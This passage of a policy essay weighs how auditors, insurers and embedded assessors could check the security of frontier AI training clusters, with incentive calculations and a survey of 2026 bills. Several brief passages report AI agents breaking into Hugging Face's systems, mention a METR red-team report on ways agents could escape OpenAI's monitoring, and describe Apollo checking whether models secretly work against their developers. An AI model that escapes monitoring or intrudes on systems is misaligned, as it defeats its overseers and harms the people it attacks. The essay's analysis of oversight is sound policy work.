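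Weil's precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages and other debts chose and paid the agency that rated them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged such bundles more accurately than its business-side colleagues did, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that the two disagreed more about a company when the borrower-paid agency had more business to lose. Neither study was an experiment, but together they are strong evidence that the client's money influenced ratings.

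Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which people trust even though manufacturers pay it. Weil replies that people who buy a toaster want it strictly tested because it might electrocute them. A stolen or dangerous AI model may mostly harm people who never bought anything from its developer.

The case for IVOs is that government can restrain them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. (Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model.) Nobody yet knows the best way to verify an AI developer, so Ball wants to try several, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". An IVO that passed a dangerous developer could lose its licence and reputation.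 Weil accepts that these threats help but expects pressure from clients to outweigh them. Weil also argues that a government with the expertise to second-guess IVOs would have much less reason to use them.

Gujarat had already tried licensing. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. None of this kept them honest, because the regulator believed the reports were worthless and barely reviewed them. That supports Weil, but auditors with the same licences became far more honest once somebody repeated their readings, which suggests that Weil's dilemma is too stark. A government doesn't have to second-guess every verdict if it can pay a second team to repeat a sample of the work. Repeat checks would work well for a cap on outgoing data or a list of accounts that can read the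 model weights, but much less well for a judgement that a model is safe, since two honest teams might disagree.

Reputation also gives auditors some incentive to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues found signs that accurate auditors could charge more even under Gujarat's old system. They expect reputation to matter more where there are few auditors, but add that American experience shows this is not enough to keep reporting reliable.

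The threat of losing a licence is weaker for an IVO with few clients. Suppose its clients are all worth the same to it, and an honest report would certainly lose it one of them, while a lenient report would lose it all of them if the government found out. An IVO with three clients does better by being honest only if the chance of the government discovering a lenient report is above one in three. With ten clients, a chance above one in ten is enough. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers.

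### Are insurers better judges because they pay for mistakes?

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers profit only if they measure risk accurately. The nuclear insurers estimated accident rates well, which supports this argument. But an insurer can measure a risk accurately without doing anything to reduce it.

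Suppose an insurer sells a developer $300 million of liability cover for a premium of $1.5 million a year. Its inspector finds a weakness that raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.2% to 0.4%. Expected claims rise from $600,000 to $1.2 million, which is still less than the premium. The insurer would like the developer to repair the weakness, but if the developer refuses and threatens to leave, the insurer makes more money by keeping the customer, at least before running costs. Outsiders face twice the risk of a harm that could be much larger than $300 million.

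Large customers can make that threat more easily than small ones. There are few frontier developers, and one that also owns data centres may buy billions of dollars of property cover from some of the same insurers. Its broker can move the whole account elsewhere, and brokers already press cyber insurers to keep assessments light. If the insurer offers a lower price for making a repair, the broker can also help the inspector by showing the client the saving.

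The penalty for a bad judgement may also come years later. If a site has a 1% chance a year of a serious theft, its insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then, the underwriter who approved the site may have collected ten years of bonuses and moved to another company. Low coverage limits further weaken the insurer's incentive to judge carefully. Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the losses would far exceed what they could pay.

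Insurers also have a legal reason to be cautious about inspecting. American courts have sometimes held an insurer liable to workers hurt by a hazard that its engineer carelessly missed. Many commercial policies therefore state that the insurer inspects only to decide whether to offer cover and at what price, and does not guarantee that the site is safe or lawful. Some states protect insurers from such lawsuits, partly to keep them inspecting. An insurer worried about liability may prefer a short visit and a vague report, since a detailed list of hazards could become evidence that it knew about them.

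The inspection report normally stays with the insurer, the policyholder and the broker, so the public seldom sees it. This is reasonable for a plan of a data centre's entrances and cameras, but it also means that an insurer can find a serious weakness, raise the premium and tell nobody outside. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, much as they already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators, and would make them liable for false assessments. Disclosure would be a clear improvement. Liability could backfire unless the law also required insurers to inspect, because they could most safely avoid it by assessing very little.

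Under Gujarat's new system, a factory could not change its auditor. A developer inspected by its insurer could replace the inspector only by switching insurers at the next renewal. American Nuclear Insurers may be strict more because reactor owners have no other liability insurer than because of the claims it would have to pay. Insurers are probably better judges than developer-paid auditors when losses are fairly frequent and fall within the policy limit. Their advantage is much smaller for the theft of a frontier model.

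### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing*, written by 48 researchers from AI evaluators, universities and companies, proposes four AI assurance levels. The levels describe how sure an auditor is of its conclusions, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
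| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One AI system and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Several systems, records of computing use, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Any system, process or decision | Tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise visits | New methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

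When the paper came out in January 2026, no one was going beyond the first level. The paper recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judged the third and fourth not yet feasible. An insurer would need the third level to rule out a large undeclared training run, because at the second level the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

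Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most assessments today. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor who depends on the company for the next contract, or for continued access, may soften a finding even if the fee for the current audit is fixed. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The candidates include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and large business customers. The paper considers insurers and regulators promising, but recommends no model because there is so little evidence, with Gujarat as one of the few exceptions. It calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

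Its other safeguards are more familiar. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and anyone moving between auditor and company should observe a cooling-off period first. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. Insurers could put this last rule straight into a policy.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave work laptops, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the six to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. However, Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its inspector.

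METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reports of the arrangement mention no fee. METR has previously accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

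Anthropic's other assessors have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An insurer should therefore check the reviewer's terms before relying on a review described as independent.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company has fallen well short of that promise.

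| Assessor | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model design | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence |
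| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | That training run only | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, for six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training | "Deep access", with few details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

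OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication, as it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But it can still withhold data by citing technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine.

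Apollo's interview terms show how much such details can matter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in another way. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that if OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal. That is a real protection, but an employee with a complaint might still hesitate, since OpenAI has to know about the statement to confirm it.

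Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that standards for such assessments do not exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

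Who pays is again unclear. News reports on the four agreements don't state any fees, although OpenAI will supply the computing for some of the tests. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. thezvi thinks its task looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. A possible buyer has influence over an assessor even without paying it.

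Short visits limit what an assessor can find, whoever pays. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

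Assessors can still publish bad news about the company that chose them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, released in October, METR described several ways in which an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how much AI is speeding up model development at Anthropic also caused alarm. METR depends on its reputation with the public and other researchers at least as much as on any one company, whereas the Gujarat auditors sold a document that hardly anyone read. This is a good reason to trust METR more than those auditors, but a weaker reason to trust whichever firm a developer might hire if METR became inconvenient.

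These assessments would be of limited use to the insurer of a training cluster. The four at OpenAI concern how models behave, so they would not establish whether a thief could copy the weights or whether the chips ran anything that OpenAI had not declared. METR's broader task at Anthropic could come closer to answering these questions, if METR chose to examine them.

### The same people on several sides

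The people who assess AI companies, insure them and propose rules for assessment and insurance often know each other well. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Dattani sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. Kvist, the start-up's chief executive, used to work on products at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Both disclosed these roles in their article with Trout.

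*Frontier AI Auditing* was written by a group that includes staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, as well as Dattani, Trout, and both Weil and Ball, who disagree about IVOs. Many of them would gain if AI companies had to buy more audits or insurance. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and without them the paper would have lacked much of the relevant expertise.

The overlap could matter more if the start-up arranged cover for Anthropic based on a METR assessment, because Dattani would then have an interest in the sale and a seat on the assessor's board. He could stay out of METR's decisions about that assessment, and the insurers putting up the money could ask a different firm to repeat part of it.

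### Remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The operator can't shop for a lenient inspector | The inspector may still do little work or take a bribe |
| Pooled fees | The inspector's pay no longer comes from the operator | The operator may still choose the inspector |
| Rotation | An inspector can't grow too close to one client | The inspector still wants to please the next one |
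| Second inspections | A false report may come to light | Both inspectors may miss the same fault |
| Publication | Outsiders can judge the inspector's work | The operator may redact the important part |
| Duty to report to a regulator | Bad news reaches someone who can act on it | The regulator may ignore it |

Rotating inspectors is the weakest of these. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest, and a new inspector at a training cluster would spend months learning the site. Three former heads of America's financial regulator supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, an approach that would suit data centres.

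Second inspections look like the most valuable remedy, because they make several of the others work better. They may be easier at a data centre than at a factory, because a second inspector can read last week's login records but can't measure last week's smoke. This only works if the operator has kept the records and can't alter them. The second inspector should work for a different firm and should not know what the first one found. At the most secure sites, both inspectors would need clearance in advance, so the operator would know who might come, though it need not be told the date.

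The cost would be small. If thirty sites each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating a fifth of the work would add about $6 million. A pooled fee of $1.2 million per site would cover the audits and the repeat work, compared with the $39.3 billion already spent at New Carlisle. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder. If only three firms can do the work, random assignment still prevents the operator from shopping for an inspector, but the operator will soon know all three firms and may one day want to hire their staff.

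Insurers could do part of this without a new law. The lead insurer on a policy could choose the inspector, have a second firm repeat a fifth of the checks, and send both reports to every other insurer sharing the risk. An operator could still look for insurers with less strict requirements, unless all the main insurers agreed on the same inspection scheme. The insurers would need to make sure that competition law allowed such an agreement.

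Publishing a full report on a data centre's weaknesses would help thieves. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The summary should at least name the inspector and whoever paid, and list what the operator refused to show.

A duty to report serious findings to a regulator would probably need a statute, since few operators would volunteer for it. It would also need penalties that the regulator was willing to use. In Gujarat, factories only slightly over the pollution limit rarely faced a serious penalty, and they did not measurably clean up even when their auditors told the truth.

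## Would cover have to be compulsory, and could it reach catastrophic harm?

Liability cover large enough to pay for serious security at a training cluster would almost certainly have to be compulsory, because the richest companies can do without it and the others would be paying mainly to protect strangers. Under a mandate, private money could cover the first few billion dollars of losses from a catastrophe, but the rest would fall on AI companies jointly, on taxpayers or on the victims. No American law requires AI developers to buy such cover, and none of the main bills before Congress is known to include that requirement.

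### Why few companies would buy it

A developer has little reason to insure against a disaster that would bankrupt it, as the earlier example of a firm with $400 million showed. Microsoft could pay a claim of several billion dollars itself, so if it bought cover, it would mostly be paying an insurer to hold money that Microsoft already has.

Trout adds that the companies most in need of cover may be the least likely to want it. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic about risk, and optimists buy too little insurance. Some companies may also expect the government to rescue them, or at least to pay for the emergency response. A careful developer that bought a large policy would bear a cost that its rivals avoided, which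 is a reason to require all developers to buy cover at the same time.

### Why few insurers would sell it

An insurer has almost no past losses from which to set a price, and it will learn little from years without a claim. If five developers each face a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, there is about a 60% chance that none of them has one in a decade. At a 0.1% risk, that chance is about 95%, although the fair price of cover is ten times lower.

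Many losses may also occur at once, as in the earlier case of ten thousand firms that use the same AI model. Suppose each firm has $1 million of cover and a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims were unrelated, the insurer could expect about 100 a year and very rarely more than 130, so $130 million would nearly always be enough. If they all come from one fault in the model, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion ready for the year when the model fails. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to make insurers wary of large policies. Cyber insurers are already cautious because so many of their customers rely on the same few cloud and software companies.

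The largest harms would cost more than insurers could pay. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Trout takes $20 billion as the limit of what commercial insurers could cover for one company, and $16 trillion is 800 times that.

CSIS reports that generative AI fails outright on three parts of insurers' standard nine-part test for new risks: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much less the insurer knows than the customer. Specialist AI policies mostly stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbots that give bad advice. But the cyber market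 took about 20 years to mature, and most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude catastrophes.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, but if the yearly chance of a full claim were 1%, the expected payout would be only $20 million a year. Most of the premium would compensate the insurer for its uncertainty about the risk.

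### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout warns against the mandate that would be easiest to pass, which would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would readily sell this cover, but they would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if allowed to, and learn about the risk only as claims came in. A $100 million limit would also be far too low to justify the $5 million safeguard in the earlier example.

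Trout's proposal covers only the few developers at the frontier, and only named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy could not exclude risks that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell this cover. The government would then offer to let the developers form a mutual, which would return unspent premiums to them, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that it can force insurers to join. Whichever was formed would probably be the only seller, so a developer could not escape a bad inspection by switching insurers.

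Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. A captive's inspector ultimately reports to the managers the mandate was meant to check. A ban may be stricter than necessary, since a captive can pass its risk to reinsurers. A law could accept a captive that reinsured, say, 80% of a $2 billion policy with unrelated companies. Those companies would then have $1.6 billion at stake and a reason to send their own engineer.

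A mutual has a milder version of the same weakness. If it had four members, each would pay about a quarter of the others' claims, so each would want the others to guard their model weights well. But the members would also elect the board that sets the rules, so if all four disliked a limit on training runs, nobody in the mutual would have much reason to impose one.

The $2 billion limit is high enough to justify the $5 million safeguard, which would save the insurer $10 million a year. If the theft could cause $200 billion of harm, the safeguard would reduce the expected harm to the public by $1 billion a year, but the insurer would still save only $10 million. The insurer would therefore turn down the safeguard if it cost $50 million, even though its benefit to everyone else would be twenty times that.

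In an earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout also proposed changing the liability rules. Developers would be liable for AI catastrophes whether or not they had been careless, up to a cap set well above what they could pay. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer. This keeps premiums down, because insurers can put all their money behind one policy instead of holding some back for claims against suppliers. But if thieves copied a model from a rented data centre because the building's owner had left a door unlocked, the victims could not sue the owner, and the owner's liability insurer would have no reason to ask about the lock. The developer would have to impose its own insurer's conditions on the owner through the lease.

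### Weil's wider one

Weil would require liability insurance for all the harms that private insurers can realistically pay for, which he calls the insurable layer. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it would not have to judge which AI models are safe. Insurers would base premiums on things they can observe before any loss, such as the computing used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer offers the model. They would charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a system was, so an operator that kept inspectors out would pay higher premiums unless a rival insurer was willing to overlook the secrecy.

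Weil accepts that premiums would barely reflect the most extreme risks, but argues that precautions against ordinary losses also reduce extreme ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the causes were weakened safeguards and failed containment, and a much worse incident could begin the same way. The argument is persuasive for login rules and caps on outgoing data, which hinder thieves whatever their aim. It is weaker for limits on training runs, because these are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes and few smaller losses would give an insurer a reason to care about them.

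For harms above the insurable layer, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. He would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the expected cost of the worse outcome was $1 billion, and a court could add about that much to the damages. The developer would have to pay this, but its insurer might not, because some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurance cover punitive damages.

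### Certification, reporting and public money

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. The private body would certify the whole company rather than each model, because developers now change their models almost weekly. The legal protection would remove some of the claims an insurer might have to pay, and so weaken its reason to inspect. But because a thief is not a customer, a hospital could probably still sue a certified developer over harm done with stolen weights.

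Schwarcz and Wolff would start with direct legal duties to report risks and incidents. For two decades, American companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, partly because regulators assumed that insurers would collect the data, which insurers never managed to do. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which AI safeguards to require, but they argue that a reporting law at least produces evidence for both. Groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute go further in a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), calling for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

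A CSIS report, funded by Fathom, proposes that the government prepare a federal backstop for insurers' catastrophic losses but introduce it only if the private market could not cope. Before introducing it, the government would build a database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports of minor incidents and compulsory reports of severe ones, and would license IVOs to check what companies tell their insurers. Weil objects that developers would shop for lenient IVOs. CSIS replies that state bills forbid IVO staff to own shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on an IVO still has its own money at risk. The second reply is stronger, because a ban on owning shares does not remove an IVO's incentive to be lenient so that companies hire it again.

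The United States has two models for a backstop. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares the cost of a large terrorist attack with insurers, up to $100 billion a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance. CSIS cites an industry report that calls the arrangement a subsidy in practice and links it to moral hazard. CSIS prefers the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes the nuclear industry pay first.

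### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Price-Anderson divides the cost of an accident that harms people outside the plant.

| Source of money | Most it pays | Who has a reason to inspect beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's private policy | $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers, which would pay the claim |
| A charge on every reactor owner after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or some $15 billion in all | The owners jointly, but each of them only a little |
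| Whatever Congress decides to add | No fixed amount | Nobody with money already committed |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted the charge per reactor for inflation in 2023, and an owner pays no more than about $25 million of it in a year. CSIS describes the federal government as a backstop to the other two sources. But for a commercial power reactor, the Act only commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public.

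Suppose better inspection would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at one plant, from 0.1% to 0.05%. American Nuclear Insurers would save $250,000 a year on average. Together, the owners of the country's 95 or so reactors would save $4.75 million, which would pay for a team of engineers. But each reactor's share is only $50,000, so no owner would pay to send that team to a competitor's plant. The owners need a joint body to do it.

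In 1975, Congress added a charge that all reactor owners would have to pay after a disaster. Trout points out that the owners did not form an effective mutual or a body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A charge due only after a disaster seems to do little to get inspections started beforehand, whereas a yearly premium is harder to ignore.

For AI, CSIS passes on the industry report's suggestion of about $500 million in private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With so few frontier developers, each would have far more at stake than a reactor owner does. If five of them shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $4 billion. Halving a 1% annual chance of a disaster that emptied the pool would save each developer an expected $20 million a year, whichever company's cluster it happened at, which is enough to give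 each a strong interest in its rivals' security.

Collecting the money would be harder. A smaller developer might not have $4 billion, and a catastrophe that frightened investors could cut the value of all five developers at once. The pool would need deposits in advance, or collateral like that required by the nuclear mutual NEIL from members with weak credit.

Lawyers would also argue about what counts as a catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses. CSIS therefore wants the law to define the event, set a threshold for the total loss and name the official who certifies it. Any such definition would be hard to apply to stolen weights, since a thief might use them in hundreds of separate break-ins over a year, none of which looked like a catastrophe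 by itself.

### The law in December 2026

Much of the outside checking of American developers still rests on voluntary promises. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also compares three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

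Both the original FRONTIER Act and its revised version rely on IVOs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July bill covered only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, and that the November rewrite would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rewrite would require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author has not endorsed the changes.

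The MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop it. Because those inputs include computing, this proposal comes closest to a legal limit on training runs. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

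Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to buy insurance in any of the three proposals. Weil wrote in July that adding one to the FRONTIER Act would take only an amendment. The SAFE draft might give insurers more to cover than the two bills with IVOs, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It is less clear whether this liability would extend to a stolen model, because the model would be doing what the thief intends.

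| Law or proposal | Status | Who checks | Does it reach data-centre owners? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Licensed IVOs | Only as developers |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | IVOs, with government approval before release | Apparently only as developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Apparently only as developers |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly the developer, which reports to the state | Only as developers |
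| Connecticut's pilot | Starts July 2027 | Up to five licensed IVOs | Not specifically, and taking part is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | Indirectly |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | In force | National authorities | Yes, if they serve outside customers |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. Its penalties are capped at $1 million, a fifth of the yearly cost of the safeguard in the earlier example, although victims can still sue for their losses. SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this year. In Connecticut, a certificate from an IVO will count as evidence in a company's favour in court but won't fully protect it. Illinois and New York now require outside audits of frontier developers, but CSIS points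 out that neither state licenses the auditors or sets rules for their independence.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering what an insurer's security inspection would check. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and it presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer that rents its cluster can meet that duty only with the owner's help. The NIS2 directive applies to data-centre and cloud companies, and lets national authorities inspect sites and order security audits. It does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data-centre service, so a developer that built a cluster only for itself might fall outside that part of the law. Neither law requires insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability cover for high-risk AI,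 but the proposal never became law.

At New Carlisle, then, an American law for developers would give Anthropic duties because it trains models there, but would give Amazon none as the owner of the chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that does name data-centre operators and would require AI sites above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year. If the reports included electricity use, an auditor could compare it with the declared number of chips, but could not use the reports to assess security.

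All of these bills face a divided government. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Clusters abroad and clusters run by governments

A mandate that applied only to training inside the United States would give developers a reason to train elsewhere. The premium alone probably would not make them leave. Even $200 million a year is about 0.5% of what New Carlisle has cost so far, and an existing data centre cannot practically be moved overseas. The conditions attached to the cover, particularly a limit on training runs, might matter more, and a company could consider them when choosing its next site.

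Congress could avoid much of this by making insurance a condition of selling a model in the United States. Developers would then need a policy covering their clusters in every country, much as a tanker needs liability cover to enter a port regardless of where it is registered. The insurer would still need permission to inspect a foreign site, and a developer that kept its model for internal use or sold it only abroad would escape the requirement.

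The government also has some power over foreign clusters through controls on the chips they use. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A similar rule could require proof of insurance for chip exports to large sites. It would work only while developers needed American chips.

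Insurance can do little to enforce safeguards at a cluster that a government runs for itself. Governments usually pay their own losses, and victims may be unable to sue them, so no insurer has money at stake. Secrecy would also keep most insurers' engineers out. Fines and public inspectors could replace premiums, as they do at the US Energy Department's nuclear sites. The department promises to cover the liability of the contractors that run those sites, and since 1988 it has been able to fine them for breaking safety rules. Inspectors at a government cluster should answer to a different agency from the one that wants the model finished.

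### Would insurers push out public inspectors?

A legislature that makes insurers responsible for safety may see less need to pay for its own inspectors. Trout calls this a very warranted concern, and argued in the earlier nuclear paper that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. But private and public rules can also strengthen each other. The threat of government action keeps private standards strict, and insurers sometimes test a safety measure and then lobby to make it law, as they did with the airbag.

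The industries described earlier support this up to a point. Michigan's inspectors kept visiting fuel tanks after private insurers took over the cover, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American Nuclear Insurers both inspect the same reactors. In both cases the state already had inspectors who understood the equipment. It would start with very few who understood training clusters, and Weil's plan is attractive partly because the government would not need AI expertise to supervise insurers. A government that relied on that advantage might never hire the experts it would need for the risks that he says insurers cannot price.

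Some of the work also requires access that private inspectors lack. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government reviews of powerful models, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Defending a cluster against foreign spies raises the same problem, because an intelligence agency may know of spying methods that an insurer's engineer does not. A mandate could reduce the danger by giving a public inspector the right to enter any insured cluster and funding the visits with a small levy on premiums. A 1% levy on a $200 million premium would raise $2 million a year from each developer.
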